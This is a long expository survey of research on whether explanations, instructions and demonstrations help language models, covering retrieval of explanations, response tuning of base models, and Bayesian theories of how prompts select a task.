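| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51% | 86.14% | +0.63 (±0.78) |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29% | 88.59% | +0.30 (±0.71) |

None of the nine differences is statistically significant. Seven are positive, and the average of all nine is about a quarter of a point, so there may be a small benefit. The margins rule out anything close to the gain of more than 35 points on the number task, but not an improvement of about half a point. By comparison, doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples improved the model without explanations by a statistically significant 1.28 points.

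### Six conditions

From the experiments with numbers, Hase and Bansal drew up six conditions for explanations to help. The first concerns the information itself, and the rest concern whether a model can learn to find and use it:

1. The model can infer the hidden information better from the input and the explanation together than from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, like the index, connects explanations to the inputs for which they are useful.
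3. Explanations of some examples are relevant enough to others to help predict their labels.
4. The classifier already has a useful way of interpreting the explanations, or can work one out from the training data.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts to train.
6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts to train.

The last two come from the difficulty of training both networks together. The retriever learns which explanations are useful only through their effect on the classifier's predictions, and the classifier learns to use explanations only if the retriever finds good ones. Training failed when Hase and Bansal trained both from the start, but worked when they froze the retriever for the first few passes through the data. They also had to start with a version of RoBERTa that had already learned to give similar vectors to sentences with similar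 meanings, because ordinary RoBERTa was no better as a retriever than a network with random parameters.

Hase and Bansal concluded that at least one of these conditions must have failed on the three datasets, but their results don't show which. The models may already have had the information, which would make the first condition fail, but other explanations also fit the results.

One possible reason is that many test sentences had no relevant explanation to retrieve, whatever the model had learned. TACRED had only 169 explanations for 68,124 training examples, and SemEval had 203 for 7,016. A rule about "'s husband" doesn't help with a sentence about where a company has its headquarters.

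In e-SNLI, by contrast, every training example has an explanation. Many probably added little, since Chen, Brahman and colleagues found that e-SNLI explanations contain hardly any information beyond the sentences and the answer. Even so, an explanation such as "Not all babies are blonde" helps with another pair of sentences only if that pair raises a similar issue, and no simple feature like an index identifies such pairs. The difficulty could come from the explanations' content, their relevance or the retriever.

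### Prior knowledge or further training

Even if the models had all the information they needed, it may not have come from pretraining, because every model in the table had trained on at least 5,000 labelled examples. The explanation about blonde babies combines a fact that RoBERTa probably learned in pretraining with the convention that a statement adding an unsupported detail counts as "neutral". A model will learn that convention from thousands of labelled pairs.

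The 2022 version of the paper is more cautious on this point. It lists three possible reasons why explanations often fail to improve performance: researchers haven't yet found the right methods, the models already store the knowledge, or the models can learn it from the labelled examples. Hase and Bansal write that they don't know which is best. The number task cannot test the second reason, but it demonstrates the third, because its hidden information was arbitrary and the model still learned it when each task had enough examples.

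None of these experiments involved prompting either. A model given perhaps a dozen demonstrations in a prompt has far less opportunity to infer an unstated rule from labels, so an explanation that adds nothing after 5,000 training examples might help a good deal after five. Finding out what pretraining alone makes redundant would require an experiment without finetuning.

In *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, Cui and Chen (2023) came closer to this by comparing frozen and finetuned models. They used Murty and colleagues' 2020 method, which attaches a fixed set of general descriptions to every sentence. For detecting married couples, one description is that the two people went on a honeymoon. The frozen language model had some earlier training on sentence pairs, after which its parameters stayed fixed and only a small classifier on top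 of it learned the task. The table gives scores out of 100 without and with these explanations. The frozen BERT figures are from Murty and colleagues.

| Model | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 52.9 → 63.5 | 49.7 → 52.4 | not tested |
| RoBERTa, frozen | 62.2 → 65.8 | 53.9 → 55.1 | not tested |
| BERT, finetuned | 75.5 → 76.0 | 57.8 → 56.9 | 66.8 → 67.0 |
| RoBERTa, finetuned | 77.1 → 75.9 | 58.8 → 57.0 | 69.2 → 68.6 |

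Explanations improved all four frozen-model scores, while finetuned models gained little or did slightly worse. These results include TACRED, for which Cui and Chen wrote 128 explanations. One would expect this pattern if finetuning supplies what the explanations would have added.

But much of the benefit to the frozen models may not have come from the meaning of the explanations. Cui and Chen replaced words in the explanations with random ones, turning "honeymoon" into "frog", for example. This didn't reduce the benefit on the Disease dataset. It did on Spouse, but even explanations made entirely of random words were better than none. They conclude that explanations help mainly by giving the model extra text to process, and that the meaning of that text matters little.

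That conclusion is too strong for Spouse, where the real words did better than random ones. Cui and Chen point out that they could match or beat the real explanations by replacing them with a few meaningless vectors and training those. But training on labelled examples can give the vectors information about the task that an explanation would otherwise provide, so their success doesn't show that the information in the explanations was useless.

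### When finetuned models do benefit

Explanations can still help a finetuned model when it learns to write them rather than read them. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. One version learned to produce only the rating, while the other learned to produce an explanation as well. The version trained with explanations predicted the ratings of unseen conversations better in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities. Hase and Bansal had considered this use of explanations unpromising on the evidence available to them.

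Other language models had written both the ratings and the explanations, so this is partly a case of one model learning from others. A rating of 3 for naturalness also gives little information about why a conversation deserved it. An explanation that mentions repetitive phrasing may help the model learn what the rating is meant to measure, which it would otherwise have to infer from many examples.

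Shah and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced each explanation with words drawn at random from all the explanations, with common words appearing more often. For naturalness, these words gave about 20% to 59% of the improvement that real explanations gave, depending on the test set. Random words from a dictionary gave little or no benefit on several test sets. They suggest that the extra text acts as noise that keeps the model from fitting the training ratings too closely. Models trained on ratings alone often got worse on new conversations after the first pass through the data.

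If scrambled text improves a model's performance as much as an explanation does, the model may already have had the information in the explanation and benefited from something else. An improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the model lacked that information. The improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of scrambled text is better evidence that it did, and in this study it was substantial.

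### Two opposed predictions

Hase and Bansal ended their 2021 paper with two predictions about larger models. The first was that as language models store more knowledge in their parameters, they will need fewer explanations to supply hidden information, although retrieving an explanation might still help them use what they have stored. The second was that models will get better at interpreting explanations and task descriptions, so a good description will greatly improve performance on some tasks.

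Some evidence for the second prediction soon appeared. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* that explanations in a prompt can help, but only for large models.

The predictions conflict only when the information is available to both the model and the person writing the explanation. Storing more knowledge doesn't help a model with a haulage firm's unpublished rule, or with a table that pairs 962 with 80, 40, 17 and 27. For such information, a model that reads explanations better can gain more from them.

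## How pretraining teaches a model to interpret instructions

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, yet it could make some use of instructions in plain English. Much of its training data consists of questions, headings and requests followed by the text they call for.

### Why prediction rewards reading a request

One page in GPT-2's training corpus quotes someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French". The next word is "parfum". A model that ignores "in French" will predict an English word there. Suppose, for illustration, that this model gives "parfum" a probability of 0.001, while a model that connects the phrase with the French word gives it 0.5. The connection lowers the loss on that word by log₂(0.5 / 0.001), or about 9 bits, so training strengthens it.

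In pretraining text, "in French" comes before thousands of different translations, and "perfume" appears in many sentences that call for something other than its French translation. A model can predict far more of these texts by learning a general procedure than by memorising individual sentences. The procedure uses one phrase to determine what to do and another to determine what to do it to, so a model that has learned it is doing something very like following an instruction. Training favours the same kind of procedure when a forum question comes before its answer, when "Ingredients" comes before a list, and when "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") comes before a summary.

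Radford and colleagues base the argument on the training objective. A translation exercise can be a single text: the words "translate to French", an English passage, then its French translation. Supervised training counts prediction errors only on the translation, while pretraining counts them on every token, including the translation's. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible.

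That is true of a perfect predictor, but it doesn't tell us how close real training will get. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models could learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. They built GPT-2's corpus from about 8 million varied web documents to capture as many natural demonstrations of tasks as possible. Although they filtered out non-English pages, about 10 MB of French remained, some of it in passages like the one about perfume.

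### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford and colleagues tested whether a phrase from ordinary web writing could select a task by giving GPT-2 news articles with "TL;DR:" added at the end. They used the first three sentences it generated as the summary. The scores below are averages of ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference summaries.

| Method | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |
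| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| The article's first three sentences | 31.55 |
| Best trained system at the time | 32.75 |

Adding "TL;DR" raised GPT-2's summarization score by 6.4 points, but the summaries barely beat random sentences and often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 had apparently learned that "TL;DR" is followed by a summary before it could summarize well.

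Translation gave a similar result. With a few pairs of sentences in the prompt, GPT-2 reached 11.5 BLEU from French to English but only 5 from English to French, slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically built dictionary. GPT-2 did better on questions about a passage. Given the passage, the conversation so far and "A:", it scored 55 on the CoQA test, which measures word overlap with the right answer. People score 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 questions. But the conversation so far included earlier questions with their answers, so the prompt contained something close to demonstrations.

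GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters, did much better on the same kind of test. Brown and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | Zero-shot | One demonstration | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, no documents) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-3's few-shot score on TriviaQA was the best at the time for any model answering without documents, including finetuned models. Demonstrations added 3.5 points on one test and 6.9 on the other, so GPT-3 got most of its score without them. Both tests are favourable cases, though, because a question followed by its answer is among the most common patterns on the web. On some other tasks, GPT-3 did badly even with demonstrations.

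### Which patterns in the corpus matter

If models learn from patterns in ordinary text how to use prompts, removing those patterns from the training data should make them worse at it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this for few-shot prompts in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024). Few web pages contain neat lists of inputs and outputs, but many contain two phrases built on the same template, which Chen and colleagues call a parallel structure. For example, one passage contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013".

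To find these pairs automatically, they trained a small GPT-2 for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether it got better at completing a later one:

strength = log p(x | c; after the step) − log p(x | c; before the step),

where x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the text leading up to it. Where the strength was high, they replaced x with a random token. They then continued pretraining four sizes of GPT-2 on the damaged text and gave the models few-shot prompts for nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word.

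Accuracy above chance fell by an average of 51.1%. Replacing the same number of tokens at random lowered it by only 1.5%. After finetuning on 128 examples of a task, both groups of models did about equally well, so the damage impaired the models' ability to pick up a task from a prompt but not their ability to learn it by training. Accuracy still fell by 37.9% when Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases alone and damaged only the other parallel structures, so repetition doesn't explain the whole effect.

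The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the method removes a source of learning and may also make the model unlearn an ability it already had. A random token at the end of a parallel phrase teaches the model that patterns from earlier in a page don't continue. Training models from scratch on text without parallel structures would be a cleaner test, but Chen and colleagues didn't have the resources to do it. All nine tasks also used demonstrations, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about instructions.

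Rare items may matter too. According to Chen and colleagues, Stephanie Chan and others trained models directly on sequences of examples in a 2022 study and found that having more rare classes improved in-context learning. How this relates to parallel structures is unclear.

Tracing an ability back to particular documents would be more direct, but the methods are still unreliable even for arithmetic. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests a technique that works backwards through every training step to estimate how much each example contributed to a result. Over thousands of steps of pretraining, the calculation overflows. Researchers can keep the numbers finite, but they still have to remove the examples and retrain to check the estimates. The models in that study had at most 152 million parameters and learned sums from web text mixed with artificial exercises. Tracing how a model came to understand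 "summarise" would be much harder.

### Getting a base model to answer

Base models seldom follow instructions, which is an obvious objection to the idea that pretraining teaches them to interpret instructions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) describes how these models usually respond to a question by repeating it, adding more questions, giving further background, or answering in a way that people find unhelpful. As with GPT-3's list of requests, these responses may just be good predictions of how the text continues, but a model that couldn't interpret the question at all might respond in the same way.

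We can tell these apart by changing the prompt so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, containing a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample requests with carefully written answers. They placed it before each of 1,000 varied instructions and used OpenAI's models to score the responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

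| Base model | Simple template, no examples | With the fixed prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples can't teach a model to handle a thousand different requests, so the base models must have been able to interpret most of them already. Some of the improvement is stylistic, however. With plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. The example answers in the better prompt opened in a friendly way, set out numbered points and ended with a summary, and engagement was one of the six qualities scored. But the helpfulness score also rose, from 3.32 to 4.22.

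Lin and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models token by token. They let a post-trained model write an answer, then checked at each position what the base model would have written next given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice was the same token at 77.7% of positions, and the token was among its top three at 92.2%. The largest differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", which set the tone or direction of a response. This method makes the two models look more alike, because the base model is always continuing an answer that the post-trained model has begun. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, the base model is no longer likely to write a list of further questions.

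### Training on responses without instructions

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and responses, so it might teach the model how responses depend on instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether it has to. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises the average of

−log p(response | instruction).

They kept the responses but replaced every instruction with an empty string, which leaves

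−log p(response | nothing).

This method, called response tuning, can teach a model what good responses look like in general, but not which response goes with which request. The training data were the 1,030 responses in LIMA, the dataset behind the superficial alignment hypothesis. At test time, the models received instructions as usual. A judge model compared their answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

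| Model | Base model's win rate | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 4.7% | 43.7% |

The training data contained no instruction-response pairs, so the models can't have learned from it how to match responses to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues also checked two ways this information could have leaked in. Some responses begin by restating the request, so they had GPT-4 rewrite the 99 that seemed to do this, and OLMo's win rate stayed at about 43%. The markers for the user's and assistant's turns might also have suggested a conversation, but Llama 2 still won 41.8% of the time when they were replaced with the neutral labels A and B.

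They then looked for the matching ability in the untouched base models. Take two instructions, each with a good response. The test is whether

p(response | its own instruction) > p(the other response | that same instruction).

The base version of Llama 2 gave the right response a higher probability than a wrong one in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models therefore ranked the right response higher at least as often as the tuned models did. They still didn't produce it, because other kinds of text, such as another question, were more probable than either response. Response tuning makes responses in general more probable, and the right one then tends to be the most probable text.

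The ranking test is fairly easy to pass, because a model could get many pairs right by matching topics, without distinguishing a request to summarise a text from a request to criticise it. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe, a model could rank the recipe above a response about tax law just because the recipe shares words with the request.

### Training on a single task

Response tuning still shows a model the kind of answer that people want. Hewitt and colleagues next trained the same base models on answers that would be wrong for almost any other request. One dataset had only poems, each paired with an instruction to write a poem with its title. The others had Python code, worked maths problems, recipes and chess games.

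| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but in its table of results that is the figure for maths problems.)

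Training on any of the datasets except chess made the models much better at unrelated requests. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems gave an ordinary explanation. So did the model trained on recipes, though its answer began with a hyphen, as the recipes had. The model trained on maths answered similar problems in the style of its training data, but the only trace of that style in most of its other answers was the string of hash signs and a number that had ended every training solution. The model trained on chess answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to predict.

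So a base model can start answering without seeing the right kind of answer. But these datasets still pair instructions with responses, and a model could learn from a set of poems that the text after a request should fulfil it. Response tuning removes the pairing but keeps suitable answers, so neither experiment shows what happens when both are removed.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then left out training altogether. They combined the base version of Llama 2 7B with a set of rules that adjusts the probability of each possible next token w after the text x:

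p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are three rules:

- **Ending.** The longer the response gets, the more probable it becomes that the response ends.
- **Fixed changes to 15 tokens.** "I", "We" and "should", for example, become less probable, because the base model often used them to begin a mistaken refusal. Some formatting symbols and the exclamation mark become more probable.
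- **Repetition.** Tokens already used in the response become less probable.

None of the rules describes how to carry out a request, yet they raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, about the same as training on poems or maths problems did. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens.

The token-by-token comparison left open the possibility that base and post-trained models choose the same token most of the time but still differ in a complicated way. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, while knowing which of the other 5% to change, and how, could take a great deal of skill. The rules, however, show that a simple change is enough to get a base model to attempt many requests.

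Adapting the model this way isn't enough to make its answers good. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the adapted model's answers, not selected for quality, and consider only one really good, an explanation of kickball. They had also adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of instructions, so the rules reflect some knowledge of how base models fail. The comparisons were against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, which is easy to beat by today's standards.

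### What the instructions add to training

At about the same time, An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tried response tuning on four newer base models, using three datasets. Human raters found 90% of the answers from Gemma 2 9B acceptable, and 84% of those from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with much less pretraining.

Ordinary instruction tuning was still better for requests with several precise requirements. On a test that scores each requirement separately, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. Gemma 2 9B met 79% and 74%. One request asked for exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. A base model can evidently understand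 the general meaning of a request from pretraining, and paired examples help it follow the details more exactly.

An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that prompted them. The models learned to refuse unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on pairs, although they needed more examples. Each refusal stated the policy behind it, so the models had read what kinds of request to refuse. But they had never seen the policy applied to a request, and had to recognise unsafe requests themselves.

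The same approach works in a prompt. An and colleagues deleted the sample requests from a version of Lin and colleagues' prompt but kept its four sample answers. Two base models scored about as well with this prompt as with the full one, and much better than with no examples. In that setting the sample requests were nearly redundant, because the models needed only examples of what an answer looks like.

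Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared instruction tuning with demonstrations over a wider range of tasks. They produced 90 instruction-tuned models from three base models, Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B. Tasks on which a base model did well with demonstrations tended to be those on which its tuned versions did well without them. Here are some average scores for Llama 2 13B, in per cent:

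| Task | In the tuning data? | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Instruction-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | No | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | No | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Yes | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| SNLI (a similar task) | Yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

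On the first three tasks, tuning had roughly the same effect as demonstrations, and it didn't help where demonstrations didn't. MNLI and SNLI are different because the tuning data included labelled examples of both, which can teach a model conventions such as what counts as "neutral".

In another experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained models to write two examples of the requested task before answering it, then gave those examples to the base model. This raised the base model's score on the questions about social situations from 36.9% to 54.1%. A tuned model can therefore turn an instruction into demonstrations that the base model can use. This suggests that the base model was already partly able to do the task, but the instruction alone wasn't enough to make it use that ability.

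Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what an instruction-tuned model can do, just as it limits the base model. The correlation they found between the two kinds of model does not fully support this conclusion, because some tasks are hard for any model of a given size, which would make the scores rise and fall together whatever tuning does. Each model was also tuned with only one pass through 20,000 examples. Post-training on a larger scale can improve a model well beyond what prompts and light adaptation achieve, as SmolLM3's scores on school maths problems showed.

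### Instructions in the pretraining data

These experiments are evidence about ordinary text only if the base models hadn't already trained on instructions. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly add instruction data to pretraining on purpose, which would make their results less surprising. They included OLMo-7B-Feb2024 because its developers had not intentionally added such data. They had no such assurance for Llama 2. Response tuning worked equally well on both models, so it doesn't require instruction data to be deliberately added to pretraining.

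Ordinary web text contains many instructions and responses that weren't written to train models. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn how answers relate to questions from sites such as Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's technical questions. GPT-2 must have learned what "TL;DR" means from text written by people, because its corpus contained no links from after 2017 and therefore no ChatGPT transcripts.

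Results from newer base models are harder to interpret because midtraining may have given the models practice on similar instructions. Web pages collected since late 2022 can also contain conversations with chatbots. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used models saved before midtraining, but this excludes deliberately added instruction data only if the developers also kept it out of the first stage of training.

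## How instructions and examples select a task the model already knows

Pretraining teaches a model many tasks, so a prompt has to show which one the user wants. "The soup was cold" could be a review to classify, a sentence to translate or the opening of a story. According to one influential theory, the model infers the task by combining what it learned in pretraining about which tasks are common with evidence from the instruction and demonstrations.

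### Inferring a task from a text

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that most documents are consistent. A short biography, for example, usually gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation, and a model that recognises this pattern can predict the text better. The paper calls such a hidden pattern a concept. One of its few-shot prompts is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Each sentence fits the biography pattern, so a model that infers concepts from documents can also infer this one from the prompt, even though no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

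This theory covers only demonstrations. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, add the instruction. If a prompt contains an instruction i, N demonstrations and a new input x, the probability that the task is t is

p(t | prompt) ∝ π(t) × p(i | t) × p(x | t) × p(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × p(x_N, y_N | t).

The prior, π(t), reflects how common the task was in pretraining. Each of the other factors is the probability of one part of the prompt if t is the task. The model's answer is an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each one is:

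p(y | prompt) = the sum over t of p(t | prompt) × p(y | x, t).

If the pretraining text came from a mixture of tasks and a model predicted it perfectly, the model's probabilities would match the formula whether or not it carried out the calculation step by step.

### A review that fits two tasks

In this example with invented numbers, a user gives a model the review "Great, another two-hour delay" and wants to know whether it is sarcastic. Most people who submit reviews to a model want to know whether they are positive or negative, so given only the review, sentiment classification is 9 times as likely as sarcasm detection. The instruction "Does the writer mean it?" is 20 times as likely to appear when the task is sarcasm detection as when it is sentiment classification, and each of the user's three demonstrations is 4 times as likely.

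| Prompt | Odds for sarcasm detection | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Review and instruction | 20 to 9 | 0.69 |
| Review and three demonstrations | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |
| All of these | 1,280 to 9 | 0.99 |

Suppose the model does both tasks perfectly and they have different answers for this input. The probability of the right answer is then the probability the model gives to the task being sarcasm detection. The instruction raises the log probability of the right answer by log₂(0.69 / 0.10) = 2.8 bits without demonstrations, but by only 0.18 bits with them.

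The instruction multiplies the odds by 20 in both cases. It adds little to the demonstrations because they have already made the right task probable, just as "by car" added little for a model that already gave driving times. An instruction can therefore be nearly redundant even for a model that uses it fully.

A model can also choose the right task and still answer incorrectly. If it recognises sarcasm only 70% of the time, an instruction that merely identifies the task can't raise its accuracy above 70%.

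### When the examples are enough

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, a model's top answer becomes the best possible one if

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

for every rival concept θ. The left side is the average evidence that the tokens of one demonstration provide for the right concept, θ*, over the rival. The right side limits how far the unnatural breaks between demonstrations can mislead the model. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence between breaks. The proof assumes that pretraining included the right concept, that the model fits its training data exactly, and that the text comes from hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random process. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

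Xie and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. When the training data had only one concept, or consisted of random sequences, extra demonstrations didn't help. In one version of the language, the model was less accurate with a few demonstrations than with none, perhaps because the format was so unlike the training documents. Accuracy could recover with more demonstrations.

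Real models follow the formula only approximately. The formula's product doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations, but reordering four of them changed the small models' accuracy by 10 to 40%, and GPT-3 is also sensitive to order. Falck, Wang and Holmes proposed another test in 2024, based on the principle that a Bayesian shouldn't expect its prediction to move in any particular direction after one more observation, since it would already have made the change. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes that language models violate this condition.

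### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

Tong and colleagues call an instruction supported if the pretraining data ever paired it with the intended task, and unsupported otherwise. An unsupported instruction may still use common words. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but in pretraining data that includes a lot of code, "revert" will mostly mean "undo".

For supported instructions, they prove that

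|M(y | prompt) − p(y | x, t*)| ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε,

where M is the actual model's probability for the answer and t* is the intended task. The rate α depends on how well each demonstration separates the intended task from its closest rival. The constant β covers everything that doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, including the prior and a single shared instruction. The last term, ε, is the gap between the actual model and an ideal Bayesian one.

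The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" give a low α because they fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Adding "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "name the capital". Tong and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of ambiguity by asking two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. The models got 16% and 20% right with eight demonstrations that fitted several rules, and 56% and 60% right with eight that pointed clearly to one rule.

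Repeating an instruction doesn't add evidence. Someone who copies the same line into every record chose its wording only once, so the formula counts it once. In the sarcasm example, four copies of "Does the writer mean it?" still favour the task by 20 to 1, not 160,000 to 1. Four familiar wordings chosen independently would each add evidence.

If an instruction is unsupported, p(i | t*) is zero, so the whole product is zero and no number of demonstrations can recover the intended task. Actual models still answer instructions with unfamiliar wording. To represent this, Tong and colleagues move gradually from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one through the space of word vectors, extending the evidence ratio between tasks along the path. If the ratio is finite at the end, the unfamiliar wording counts against the intended task by a fixed amount, which enough demonstrations can outweigh.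 Suppose that an unfamiliar instruction favours sentiment classification by 100 to 1 in the earlier example. The odds against sarcasm detection are then 900 to 1. Five demonstrations make sarcasm detection slightly more likely than not, and eight raise its probability to 0.99.

The guarantee no longer holds if every demonstration comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, because each instruction can add evidence for the wrong task. If each wording favours the wrong task by 4 to 1, it exactly cancels the demonstration beside it, and at 5 to 1, adding demonstrations makes the model worse. A few typos among otherwise familiar instructions do less harm, provided that the evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the total evidence the typos add for the wrong task.

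These theorems assume a finite set of tasks, each with a positive prior, and demonstrations that are independent examples of one task. They also assume that any two tasks can be distinguished from demonstrations. The bounds hold once N is large enough, but the theorems don't give a threshold. For unsupported instructions, the evidence ratio must also stay finite, and ε must be small for the bound to be useful.

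In a controlled test with three arithmetic tasks, Tong and colleagues compared small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with the ideal predictor and found that ε was often large. When the unfamiliar instruction was close to a familiar one, the transformers' probabilities differed from the predictor's by at most 0.10 on average with 64 demonstrations. When it was four times as far away as familiar instructions typically are from each other, the gap was 0.56. We can therefore infer little from a proof about the ideal predictor about how the model handles such unfamiliar wording.

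They also gave Qwen3-235B up to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition with misleading symbols. When every sum used "×" in place of "+", the first few demonstrations greatly changed the probabilities of the correct digits, but later ones changed them less. When the symbols varied between "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities continued to jump even after many demonstrations. The theory predicts this pattern, but the test used one model and one sum, and nobody knows whether pretraining had ever paired those symbols with addition.

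### What an instruction is worth in examples

In the sarcasm example, the instruction provides as much evidence as about 2.2 demonstrations (log 20 / log 4). *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure. If a model reaches a certain error with a description and n demonstrations, but would need n* demonstrations without the description, the description is worth n* − n demonstrations.

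They calculated this value for an ideal Bayesian predictor. Each task consists of five hidden weights that determine how an input becomes an output, and a description gives an estimate of the weights.

| Description | Worth with no demonstrations | Worth after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and reliable | 106 | 103 |
| Equally precise, but with a 10% chance of being about another task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
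| Equally precise, but covering only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

The reliable description remains equivalent to the same number of demonstrations, but it reduces the error less as demonstrations accumulate. It lowers the average squared error from about 50 to 0.05 before any demonstrations, but only from about 0.053 to 0.025 after 100.

The other two descriptions become more valuable as demonstrations accumulate. A description that might be about another task is risky to rely on until the demonstrations show whether it fits. A partial description leaves two weights unknown, and those cause nearly all of the error at first. Once the demonstrations have determined those two, knowing the other three precisely matters more. Demonstrations can therefore make an instruction redundant or supply the information it lacks.

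Nguyen and colleagues then tested language models on a simpler task, estimating a hidden average from a few noisy numbers. Some prompts also stated where the average was likely to lie and how precise that statement was. The most precise description helped an ideal predictor that knew only what the prompt said as much as 34.6 demonstrations would. Without reasoning before the answer, none of the five models tested gained even a third as much from it. With reasoning, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as the ideal predictor. The prompts contained the same information in both cases, so the models without reasoning were underusing it.

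How much a model relies on a description can also depend on its training. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on data in which a tenth of the descriptions were irrelevant. When tested without demonstrations on descriptions that were all relevant, the networks still underused them, gaining only 60% of the possible benefit. Ordinary instructions rarely indicate how precise or reliable they are, so language models have to infer this from the wording. Most of these experiments didn't test that inference.

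### Tasks outside the pretraining data

In the formula, a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. Similarly, demonstrations of concepts absent from pretraining didn't help the small models that Xie and colleagues trained. Task recognition means identifying a task learned in pretraining, while task learning means picking up a rule that pretraining didn't supply. A strict version of the theory rules out task learning. Researchers use randomly labelled demonstrations to try to separate the two in language models.

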